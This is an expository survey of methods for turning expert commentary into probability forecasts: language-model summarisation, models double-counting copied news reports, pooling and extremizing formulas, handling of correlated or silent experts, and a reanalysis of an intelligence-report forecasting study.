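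Strong models can describe disagreement well when the prompt is designed for it. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026), models summarised sets of film reviews, and GPT-4.1 graded from 1 to 10 how clearly the summaries showed where critics disagreed. GPT-5 scored 6.7 and the small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.2, partly because it sometimes produced broken text. The researchers then used another model to record what each critic thought of aspects such as the plot, script and performances, and a formula to merge these records into one position. When Llama only had to put the merged position into words, it scored 6.4. For forecasts, the records are worth keeping too, because the merged position doesn't show who held which view.

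### One source counted several times

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is higher, because their sample contained only about 28% of the collection it came from.

They then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on their training data, and gave the models news reports of each claim. The table shows the share of claims each model judged true.

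| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

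The two small models were far more likely to believe a report when they saw three copies of it than when they saw one, and the note made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed the report 64% of the time with one copy and 76% with three, but this difference was not statistically significant. The note affected it too strongly, reducing the share to zero. The share should have stayed near 64%, because three copies of a report provide only as much evidence as one.

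Reports that repeat the same source in different words matter most for expert commentary, because columnists who attended the same briefing describe it in their own words. These reports are also hard to detect. Software that compares wording detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a model had rewritten.

Other experiments also found that models give repetition too much weight. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models mostly preferred repeated claims without a named source to claims with a named source. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models give too much weight to several papers from the same clinical trial, even when they can recognize that the papers share a trial.

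Telling a model to count each source once can make its estimates less accurate. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction on artificial problems with two sources, three reports from each, and a correct probability that could be calculated. The instruction brought Claude Haiku 5.5 closer to the correct answer when reports from the same source were exact copies, but took it further away when the reports made independent errors, because the second and third reports then contained real information. Adler and Berg may likewise have judged the briefing independently, in which case ignoring Berg would discard evidence. It is better to record that they share a source and decide later how much weight to give them.

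Models may also give higher probabilities just because they have more to read. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave small models 500 forecasting questions, of which 15% resolved yes. Without any news, Qwen2.5 7B gave an average probability of 33% and had a Brier score of 0.159. With summaries of up to ten articles, the average rose to 49% and the score worsened to 0.250. Making a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any, and taking the median improved the score to 0.222, which was still worse than using no news. The result may not hold for larger models or for expert opinions, which, unlike news reports, often argue that something will not happen.

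### Document order

The order of the documents seems to matter least. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one supportive, one neutral and one opposed), with each set presented in all six possible orders. The summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but order had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order.

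Larger models are less sensitive to order, at least when they only have to find a fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by less than 3 points in each of four languages, while the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, varied by up to 10. Balancing opposing arguments is a different task, so summarizing the material in two or three orders and comparing the results is still worthwhile.

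### Getting more out of a summary

Summaries cost little to produce and can cover far more commentary than anyone could read. They also keep the experts' reasons, which readers need in order to revise the average forecast of 47% when circumstances change. If Valdoria and Estria settle their fishing dispute in March, for example, someone who read a good summary will know that Dahl's main objection no longer applies and that the May election matters less.

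Forecasts with a poor Brier score can still contain useful information. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the news summaries slightly improved discrimination. With the summaries, Hermes 3, another small model, gave events that occurred a higher probability than events that did not in 75% of comparisons, up from 72% without them. Its Brier score still worsened from 0.192 to 0.226 because its probabilities were too high overall. An analyst with enough past cases can correct that bias.

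Several changes to the procedure reduce the losses:

- **Ask for each author's certainty first.** When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one phrase at a time and asked how certain it was, the model chose the right level 78% of the time, though it did worst on "possible". In its ordinary summaries, it preserved the level for only 46% of the findings it kept. A required certainty field in a table of positions therefore catches hedges that would otherwise disappear.
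- **Count the positions.** "Three for, one against, one conditional" is harder to misread than "most analysts". Aghaebe and colleagues describe earlier work in which models counted opinions before summarizing them. This helped larger models to cover minority views but was less reliable with small ones.
- **Link every sentence to a quotation.** As with extracted records, this lets a reader check the wording. The program should also list any document that the summary doesn't cite, because its author's opinion may be missing.
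- **Check the finished text.** *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary omits words like "may" or presents particular people's claims as a broader consensus. A second model can answer them, but a person should check a sample. In the study of public opinions, general-purpose models' ratings of summaries never correlated with human ratings above 0.4.

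With these changes, the summary of the five commentaries might read:

> Three of five commentators think a deal is more likely than not, two of them because of the same ministry briefing. Another rules it out because of fishing rights. The fifth thinks a deal is very likely if the opposition wins in May and otherwise expects the talks to fail.

This version is longer than the first, but readers are much less likely to mistake it for a forecast of 75%. The table is still the better source for anyone who needs a number.

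## Combining many extracted views into one probability

Once readers or a program have turned the texts into numbers, the analyst has a table with a row for each expert and a column for each question. Most of the cells are usually empty, because experts write about what interests them. With two more questions added, the table for the five commentators on Valdoria and Estria might look like this:

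| Commentator | Trade agreement by the end of 2027 | Opposition wins in May | Fishing dispute settled before the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 70% | – | – |
| Berg | 60% | 45% | – |
| Costa | 60% | – | – |
| Dahl | 5% | – | 5% |
| Evans | 39% | – | 5% |

Evans's 39% relies on the analyst's assumption that the opposition has a 40% chance of winning.

The fact that three of the five experts expect an agreement doesn't imply a 60% probability, because a count only records which side of 50% each expert is on. If nine of ten experts give an event 60% and the tenth gives it 40%, then 90% of them expect it to happen, but their average forecast is 58%. That share would still be 90% if the nine had said 99%.

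### Three averages and a correction

The simplest pool of *k* probabilities is their mean:

Mean = (1/k) Σ pᵢ

The median is the middle value when the probabilities are in order, or the average of the two middle values if *k* is even. The third common method averages log-odds, which stretch the ends of the scale so that the step from 98% to 99% counts for much more than the step from 50% to 51%:

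L = (1/k) Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Pooled probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The analyst can then move any pooled probability *p* away from 50% or towards it:

Corrected probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This multiplies the log-odds by *a*. Forecasters call the correction "extremizing" when *a* is above 1. A value below 1 makes the forecast more moderate. The table applies the formulas to the five views on the trade agreement.

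| Pool | Uncorrected | Away from 50% (a = 2) | Towards 50% (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47% | 44% | 48% |
| Median | 60% | 69% | 55% |
| Mean of log-odds | 41% | 33% | 46% |

The uncorrected pools differ by 19 points, mostly because of Dahl, and extremizing widens the gap to 36. Dahl wrote "There will be no deal", which a coder could just as reasonably have recorded as 1%. That would lower the mean by less than a point and leave the median unchanged, but reduce the log-odds pool from 41% to 34%. Recording it as 0% would make the log-odds infinite and the pool 0%, regardless of the other experts' forecasts.

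In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) analyzed forecasts from the IARPA tournament, changing every 0 or 1 to 0.01 or 0.99. They found that averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Cancelling out random errors gained 0.07, but the average lost 0.02 by being too close to 50% and by discarding information. Averaging on the probit scale, which resembles log-odds, avoided most of that loss, and they recommend it when there are no past results to learn from. When a coder assigns the probabilities, instead of the forecasters themselves as in the tournament, one unhedged sentence coded near 0 or 1 can dominate a log-odds average, so the median is a useful check.

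When a question has more than two possible answers, averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from the online post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, each of three experts gives 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total below 100%, while averaging the probabilities themselves gives each a third. An analyst who prefers log-odds has to rescale the results.

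### Away from 50% or towards it?

The argument for extremizing is that experts often have different evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip land heads, so each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads, and any average of their forecasts is also 2/3. But someone who knew about both flips would say 3/4. The correction formula turns 2/3 into 3/4 when *a* is about 1.6.

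With more experts, overlap in their evidence can make a very large difference to the combined probability. Suppose an event starts at 50% and nine experts each have evidence that raises it to 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. If the pieces of evidence are related only through the event itself, the odds multiply to (3/2)⁹, or about 38 to 1, which is 97%. If all nine experts read the same report, the combined probability is still 60%. A reader can't tell which case applies from the forecasts alone. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the less the experts' information overlaps, the larger the correction to their average should be.

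Overlap can even reverse the correction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows this with loan defaults, but the example works equally well with the coin. One expert sees two heads and says 75%. Another sees a head and a tail and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different flips, three were heads and the right answer is 4/6, or 67%. If they had one flip in common, there were only three flips, two of them heads, and the right answer is 3/5, or 60%.

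Lichtendahl's team also argues that the correction should start from the base rate, the frequency everyone would expect without special information, which is often far from 50%. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a forecast of 30% is a strong prediction of rain. The formula above with *a* = 2 would lower it to 16%. If B is the log-odds of the base rate, a better version is

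Corrected log-odds = B + a(L − B)

This raises the forecast to 62%. The difference matters for wars, coups and treaties, which are rare in most years.

Extraction noise is a reason to move extreme probabilities toward the average, because an unusually high or low number is partly the result of misreading. Each of Lehner's readers had a reliability of 0.70, so the best guess at what readers in general would say keeps only 70% of one reader's distance from the average. The average imputed probability in that study was about 66%, so one reader's 90% becomes 83%. The mean of three readers has a reliability of about 0.88, so a mean of 90% becomes 87%.

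Noise can also pull a mean of many probabilities toward the middle, because errors near the ends of the scale mostly point inward, as with the average reading of "impossible". Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues give this as a reason why averages are too close to 50%. A mean of many readings may therefore need extremizing, even though a single noisy reading tends to need moderating.

Evidence from coded texts also doesn't settle whether to move probabilities toward or away from 50%. The 2,013 intelligence forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* were underconfident once their wording was translated into numbers, so moving them away from 50% would have helped. The forecasts in Lehner's fourteen documents were slightly overconfident. Both results are for individual forecasts, not for pools of several authors' forecasts. For pools, a theoretical analysis in *Combining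 Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that extremizing is needed more often than not, but can also make a forecast worse.

### Fitting the correction to resolved questions

An analyst with enough resolved questions can estimate the correction. The usual method is logistic regression, which finds the values of *c* and *a* that make the recorded outcomes most probable:

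Log-odds of the event = c + aL

The constant *c* moves every forecast up or down, which can correct a shared misreading, and *a* controls how extreme the forecasts are. To test their formulas, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues set one question aside, fit the formulas to all the others, and forecast the missing question. They repeat this for every question.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) uses a formula with a single parameter, *a*, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) sets *a* to 2, based on a previous year's tournament. That value is unsuitable for extracted forecasts because it comes from people who typed in their own probabilities, so it doesn't account for extraction noise.

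With few questions, the estimate is almost useless. Suppose every pooled forecast is either 20% or 80% and the forecasts are well calibrated, so the true value of *a* is 1. With 200 independent questions, the estimate will fall between about 0.75 and 1.25 in 95% of cases. With 20, the range is about 0.2 to 1.8, and the correction could turn 80% into anything from 57% to 92%. With five, there is a one-in-three chance that the outcome forecast as more likely occurs on every question, which makes the best-fitting *a* infinite.

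The post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that extremizing gives the analyst one more number to choose. This is a serious worry when the data can't determine it. One remedy is to pull the estimate of *a* towards 1. An analyst who believes beforehand that *a* is 1, give or take 0.3, should move only about a third of the way from 1 to an estimate based on 20 questions, so an estimate of 2 becomes about 1.4. With a handful of questions, it is better to leave *a* at 1.

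### Experts who share a source

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that experts make different mistakes. If each of *k* forecasts has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

Variance of the mean's error = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent opinions that would be equally reliable:

Effective number of opinions = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

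If ten columnists' errors each have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the error of their mean forecast has a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 6 if their errors were independent. The ten are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent columnists. Adding ninety more of the same kind raises this effective number only to 3.3, close to the maximum of 1/ρ.

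The same expression gives the experts' total weight in Lichtendahl's model, where ρ is the correlation between their information. If the correlation is zero, each expert gets a weight of 1, so their evidence adds up in full. If there are two experts and the correlation is 0.75, each gets a weight of 0.57, for a total of 1.14. This is only slightly more than the total of 1 in an ordinary average.

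Analysts rarely have enough resolved questions to estimate ρ for particular columnists, but they can often see where a view came from. Adler and Berg, for example, both relied on the same ministry briefing. Averaging their forecasts to 65% and counting that as one opinion alongside the other three lowers the mean from 47% to 42% and the median from 60% to about 50%. This gives the two too little weight if they judged the briefing independently. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, they would count as 1.33 opinions and the weighted mean would be 44%.

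An expert who gives the same forecast in five interviews still counts only once. Columnists who quote one another are harder to handle. If one columnist cites another's forecast and adds an argument about exports, only the argument is new evidence.

When an expert has changed position, the latest statement should replace the earlier ones. Dana and colleagues measured the effect of recency on 113 geopolitical questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days. The simple mean of all forecasts scored 0.283 on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, and using only the most recent fifth improved the score to 0.249. Dropping old essays could have a larger effect, because essays stay in circulation for years.

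### Silent experts

An empty cell may mean that the expert has no opinion, thinks the event too unlikely or too obvious to mention, wrote an article that was rejected, or discussed the event somewhere the analyst didn't look. None of these is a forecast of 50%, which would be a high probability for a war.

Suppose ten specialists follow a border dispute. Three think there is a 40% chance of war and publish articles about it. The other seven put the chance at 2% and write about something else. The mean of the published forecasts is 40%, and assigning 50% to each of the other seven raises it to 47%. The mean of all ten specialists' actual forecasts is about 13%. This problem is similar to reporting bias within a document, but it affects which people appear in the table.

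Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had planned to use 50% as the crowd's forecast when nobody had yet answered a question, but they dropped those cases instead, only 27 of more than 55,000. To score forecasters over the whole life of a question, they gave anyone who had not yet answered the median score of those who had. This gives latecomers a neutral score but doesn't estimate what they believed.

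The simplest option is to leave empty cells out of the average. This assumes that experts who didn't address a question would have given the same average forecast as those who did. That is plausible if they were silent because they cover another country, but not if it was because they saw nothing to worry about.

The analyst can also model why cells are empty. Suppose an expert who puts the chance of war at 40% has a 60% chance of publishing, and one who puts it at 2% has a 10% chance. If six experts publish estimates of 40% and one publishes an estimate of 2%, the plain mean is 35%. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its chance of publication makes the six count as ten experts and the one count as another ten, which lowers the mean to 21%. The analyst has to get the publication chances from another source, because they can't be worked out from the published articles. The method also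 fails if nobody with the low estimate publishes.

A milder model uses the questions that several experts answered to estimate each expert's general tendency to give high or low probabilities, so it can correct for a question that attracted mostly pessimists. It still assumes that whether an expert addresses a question is unrelated to anything unusual about their view of it, and it needs more questions answered by several experts than most tables contain.

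An analyst can also carry forward an expert's last known view. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues did this for days when a forecaster made no update. This assumes nothing has changed, which is reasonable over a week but weak for a column written two years ago.

The most reliable remedy is to ask the experts who haven't published a forecast. This is expensive, some won't reply, and for past events they already know the outcome. Asking a random sample of them is cheaper, and the replies can also be used to estimate the publication probabilities in the model. If asking is impossible, the analyst can at least report how much the missing forecasts could change the mean. If three of ten experts forecast 40% and the other seven forecasts are missing, the mean of all ten could be anywhere from 12% to 82%.

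### Weighting by track record

In tournaments, giving more weight to people who have been accurate clearly helps. After keeping only recent forecasts, Dana and colleagues weighted them by each forecaster's past accuracy, which improved the score from 0.249 to 0.217. Extremizing then improved it only to 0.210. The weights ranged from 0.1 to 1 before the researchers raised them to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst.

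Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one tournament season and the next. The accuracy measure also rewards answering many questions, so part of this correlation may reflect steady participation. The correlation between past accuracy and the accuracy of a single forecast was only 0.13. Selecting forecasters with good records before pooling their forecasts still gave some of the clearest improvements in the tests.

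Published experts seldom have a long enough record for this. If two authors each make well-calibrated 75% forecasts about six events, with no events in common, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 0.12 from chance alone. Reducing that to 0.025, half the size of a real gap of 0.05, would take about 150 scored events per author. With records as short as six events, weights as unequal as those in the tournament would mostly reflect luck.

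Experts also choose what to write about, and those who choose easy questions get better scores. To correct for this, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared each forecaster with others who answered the same question, but a sparse table often doesn't allow that comparison. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues treated forecasters without a record as if they had always answered 50%, which is probably too harsh on an established specialist whose first forecast has just entered the table.

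### Does good reasoning show in the text?

Since track records are short, researchers have looked for signs of accuracy in the written explanations that accompany forecasts. Zong and colleagues used explanations from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Their programs could tell the 500 most accurate forecasters from the 500 least accurate about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The more accurate forecasters wrote more, hedged more, and more often quoted sources and referred to past events.

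Zong and colleagues found the opposite when they compared forecasts by the same person. In about 16,000 notes on company earnings by 19 financial analysts, the more accurate forecasts contained *fewer* uncertain statements. They suggest that skilled people hedge more overall, but that anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. Either way, someone pooling extracted forecasts shouldn't use hedging as a sign of quality, because the hedging has already determined the imputed probability and would be counted twice.

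Other features look more useful. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied whether forecasters used comparison classes, which are similar past cases that show how often an event happens. Asked whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Using comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18 in one tournament and 0.32 in another. In the same two tournaments, weighing opposing considerations correlated with accuracy at 0.20 and 0.28, and tentative wording at 0.17 and only 0.03.

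Language models can check for many such features at once. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o score 55,463 rationales for 60 patterns, such as reliance on gut feeling, statistical reasoning and extreme confidence, for about $400. They combined the scores into one measure of quality, which had a correlation with accuracy of 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters, compared with 0.06 and 0.39 for older text-analysis methods. The questions dated from 2011 to 2015, so the answers might have been in the model's training data. But on questions that resolved in 2025, after that data ended, the correlations were still 0.16 and 0.46.

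Human ratings predicted accuracy less consistently. In the tournament, readers' ratings of single rationales had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, although in the 2025 data the correlation was 0.19, slightly better than the model's. The tournament raters strongly favored long rationales, but length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. An analyst who gives more weight to the most thorough-looking essay may be making the same mistake.

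These results may not carry over to essays. GPT-4o saw each forecaster's probability next to the rationale, and one of the most useful patterns was whether the two agreed. That comparison is impossible when an essay contains no numbers. Tournament forecasters also write to be accurate, while columnists write partly to persuade, and editors revise their prose. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues recommended testing such measures on media commentary and intelligence estimates, where authors are vaguer and often mix analysis with advocacy.

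Even in tournaments, the scores were more useful for identifying weak forecasts than the best ones. Average accuracy rose steeply across the lowest-scoring third of rationales and then almost leveled off. When Karvetski, Huang and colleagues pooled thirty forecasts per question, keeping only those with the best-scoring rationales improved the median only slightly, because the median already limits the influence of outliers. Selecting people by the average score of all their rationales worked better, but it requires several texts from each expert.

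## Using the texts as evidence for a fresh forecast

The methods described so far all try to recover what an author believed. Someone who only wants to know whether an event will happen can skip that step. They can turn the text's claims into questions with resolution criteria and ask a crowd, a prediction market or a language model to answer them, with the text as part of the evidence. Whoever answers can discount a weak argument and consider news the author never saw. But the resulting probability is not the author's, so it can't be used to judge the author's accuracy.

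For the five commentaries on Valdoria and Estria, the main question would be whether the two governments will sign a trade agreement by December 31, 2027, with a rule about whether a preliminary deal counts. Evans's commentary suggests three more: how likely the opposition is to win in May, how likely a deal is if it wins, and how likely a deal is if it loses. A forecaster can answer all three, whereas a coder looking for Evans's own probability had to leave the cell blank or borrow a figure from the polls.

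### Ninety-nine questions from intelligence reports

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) provides the most direct comparison of the two approaches. It used 41 reports that American intelligence analysts published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each gave the consensus of several analysts from different agencies, who were among the most expert on its subject.

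Access to these reports is restricted, so the paper explains the procedure with an invented passage, which warns that fighting is more likely to spread across Country X over the coming year and that Group 1 might confront Group 2's militia. The researchers used the passage to write a question about whether the two groups would have a lethal confrontation before January 1, 2014. A confrontation counted as lethal if it killed at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side. The resolution criteria also specified who belonged to each group and required a major news source to confirm the event. Independent reviewers from the organization that produced the reports then checked and edited the questions.

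The researchers wrote 71 precise questions like this one and left another 28 loosely worded, such as "Will elements of Group 1 seek to confront Group 2's militia?" The loose questions had no resolution criteria, so the prediction market's administrators decided the outcomes at their discretion.

The market was open only to members of the intelligence community. Several hundred people regularly used it to buy and sell shares in possible outcomes, paying with points instead of money, and the price of a share served as the market's probability. Separately, five experienced analysts who didn't take part in the market read the reports. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in this order:

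1. their own, before reading the report
2. the one the report implied
3. the one the report implied in light of later events
4. their own, after reading the report

The second of these is the imputed probability. Lehner's earlier work used it too, but here readers had to apply the report to an event someone else had defined. All five readers had other duties, so most questions had only two or three readers and 16 had one. Stastny and Lehner compared the readers' figures with the market's prices on the days the readers submitted them.

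The mean absolute error was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The reports were also hard to interpret. Readers imputed probabilities 50 points or more apart on 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers.

The market had newer information than the reports, because its prices changed daily and the questions went online between 13 and 237 days after a report's publication. But its lead shrank as this delay grew, from 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.117 for 36 to 50 days and 0.017 for longer ones. If newer information explained the lead, the lead should have grown with the delay. Readers could also allow for later events in their third estimate, but its error was 0.394, which closes only about a fifth of the gap.

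Neither check is conclusive. The questions with long delays came from different reports and may have differed in other ways. A reader who applies an old report to new events still has to interpret it, and several hundred traders together know more than one reader. But newer information probably explains only part of the market's lead.

### Why the probabilities were too high

Both the reports and the market greatly overestimated how much would happen. The table groups the questions by the probability each gave.

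| Probability | Reports: questions | Reports: share that occurred | Market: questions | Market: share that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

These figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events occurred. The average probability, calculated from the midpoint of each range, was about 43% for the reports and 35% for the market. Answering "no" to every question would have given a mean absolute error of 0.18, far lower than either the reports' or the market's, although nobody could have known in advance that so few events would occur.

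The market's lower probabilities would therefore have been enough to give it a better score, but its forecasts also better distinguished events that occurred from those that did not. Its discrimination index, calculated from the table, is 0.052, compared with 0.023 for the reports. The difference is uncertain because most of the market's figure comes from six events with market probabilities above 80%, all of which occurred.

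One possible reason for the overestimates is that the question writers narrowed the events. Suppose a report implies a 60% chance of widespread violence, and half of all such outbreaks would include a week with 100 deaths. The narrower event then has a 30% chance, and a reader who uses the report's 60% gives double the right figure. The invented passage doesn't say how deadly the violence might be, so a reader would have to guess.

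Narrowing was probably not the main cause. If it had been, the reports should have done better on the loosely worded questions, which stayed closer to the original language, but their error was 0.427 on those and 0.412 on the precise ones. The market's errors were 0.300 and 0.305, respectively. This is a rough test, because there were only 28 loose questions and the errors don't show how much of the problem was overestimation. But narrowing also can't explain why the market's probabilities were too high, since its traders were forecasting the narrower event directly.

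The choice of passages is a more likely cause. The researchers picked passages that could become good questions, and these may often have been warnings of dramatic change, which usually doesn't happen within a few months. In Lehner's earlier study, coders wrote out nearly every forecast in a document, and 61% of the events occurred. Stastny and Lehner had no firm explanation but thought their questions were especially hard. Anyone writing questions from texts should include some about things staying the same, and should let readers answer that the text doesn't address the event.

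### Were the readers reporting their own opinions?

In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data and argued that they don't show the market was more accurate than the reports. Readers had to state their own forecast just before they imputed one to the report on the same scale, and Mandel thinks they could not then put their own aside, much as judges have trouble disregarding evidence they know to be inadmissible. The correlation of 0.52 between readers' own forecasts and their imputed ones seemed to confirm this. If so, Stastny and Lehner had largely compared the market with five other analysts, not with the reports.

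Imputation bias of this kind matters for any method that relies on readers, because the report's apparent accuracy would depend on who read it. The five readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. The table combines the errors that Stastny and Lehner reported with Mandel's Brier scores.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
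| Imputed from the report | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Imputed, allowing for later events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after reading | – | 0.150 |

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, objected that the correlation can be explained without bias. If someone predicts Toronto's average temperature for each month of the next year and then copies a weather site's predictions, the two lists will be highly correlated because both are higher in summer, although copying involves no bias. Similarly, a reader will often agree with a report that a coup is less likely than a border clash.

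To separate bias from this agreement, they compared each reader's imputed probabilities with *other* readers' personal ones. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 within the same reader. (This second figure is lower than Mandel's 0.52 because they calculated it for each reader and then averaged.) The squares of these correlations give the share of variance that one set of numbers explains in the other, so

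Share due to bias ≈ 0.43² − 0.26² ≈ 0.12

or about 12% of the variance in the imputed probabilities. This agrees with a simpler test in the original paper. If three readers' imputed probabilities average 40%, a reader who personally believes 60% should be no more likely than anyone else to impute more than 40%. In fact, readers' own and imputed probabilities fell on the same side of the average in 129 of 211 cases, or 61%.

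The reply shows that the 0.52 correlation can't all count as bias, but 12% may be too low. Bias can also affect the correlation between different readers, which Lehner and Stastny assume it can't. Analysts who follow the same news tend to share beliefs, so if each reader's imputed probabilities lean toward their own beliefs, they will also lean toward their colleagues'. Subtracting the 0.26 then removes some of the bias along with the agreement that has other causes. Even if all of Mandel's correlation were bias, though, it would account for only 0.52², or 27%, of the variance. The bias also varied between readers, with a correlation of 0.15 within one reader and 0.73 within another.

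Mandel also found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of the five readers' own forecasts and the accuracy of their imputed ones. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because no question went to all five readers. A reader who happened to get hard questions would have done badly on both kinds of forecast, which could produce a high correlation even without bias.

A more serious problem for Stastny and Lehner's conclusion is that the readers' own forecasts, made alone and before reading, were about as accurate as the market's by Brier score. This undermines the paper's suggestion that the market beat the reports because it combined many people's judgments. The market did better by mean absolute error (0.302 compared with 0.371), but that measure favors extreme forecasts. The reports still scored worse than both the market and the readers' own forecasts, but the study can't show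 whether analysts would gain anything from a market that they wouldn't gain from asking an experienced colleague.

The score of 0.150 for readers' forecasts after reading is doubtful, though it would otherwise be the strongest support for using reports as evidence. Its difference from the market's score isn't statistically significant (p = 0.087), and the figure may also be a mistake. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.150 can't have a standard deviation above √(0.15 × 0.85), or 0.357, and they reach this limit only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. Mandel reports a standard deviation of 0.355, so nearly every reader would have had to finish close to 0% or 100% on nearly every question. Yet the one example in the original paper is a reader who finished at 25%. An error of scale that turned 25% into 0.25% would produce figures like these, because the average score would then be close to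 the share of events that occurred. Stastny and Lehner themselves found no significant improvement from reading, after which 113 forecasts were more accurate and 91 were less accurate.

The two sides also disagree about what an imputed probability should measure. Mandel treats it as an estimate of what the report's authors meant, so readers' own opinions contaminate it. Lehner and Stastny reply that they measured the reports as readers understood them, and that authors who write "a fair chance" may have had no number in mind. On this view, any bias is part of how the reports failed to communicate. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know how useful a report is to its readers, but it doesn't help compare the judgment of two authors, because the same author would get a different score from different readers.

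Better experiments could avoid the problem. Mandel suggests giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working as usual, some using the official probability terms and others using numbers. That would test the analysts' forecasts without anyone having to interpret a report. For existing texts, the simplest improvement is to have one group give the personal probabilities and another give the imputed ones.

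### When the reasons are worth more than the conclusion

Readers changed their own forecasts after reading a report in 190 cases. In 153 of them, they moved toward the probability they thought the report implied, which made the forecast more accurate 72 times and less accurate 81 times. In the other 37, they moved away from it, as when one reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. Moving away made the forecast more accurate 32 times and less accurate 5 times.

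Stastny and Lehner conclude that readers must have learned something from the reports besides the forecasts. Each report contained a detailed analysis of what was driving events, and a reader could accept that analysis while rejecting the forecast. A report might contain a forecast of fighting and an explanation that violence depends on whether a militia gets new weapons. A reader who knows that the weapons never arrived can then use that explanation to lower the forecast.

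The readers' third estimate fits this explanation. When they changed their own forecasts, they moved toward what the report implied in light of later events in 179 cases and away from it in 9. So most of the 37 changes that went against the original report were probably consistent with its reasoning, applied to newer facts.

But the improvements could simply reflect how few of the events happened. About 82% never did, so lowering a forecast usually made it more accurate, whatever the reason for lowering it. If all 37 changes were downward, about 30 of them should have helped by luck alone, and 32 did. The paper doesn't report how many were downward. The researchers also singled out these 37 cases, a small part of the data, after seeing the results.

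The idea is plausible enough to test properly. A researcher could give one group of forecasters the whole report, a second group the analysis without the conclusions, and a third group only the conclusions. If the second group did best, it would be worth preserving experts' reasons even when their predictions are poor. Until then, keeping the arguments rather than reducing each text to one probability is a sensible precaution when preparing texts for a crowd or a model.

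### Forecasting models that read articles

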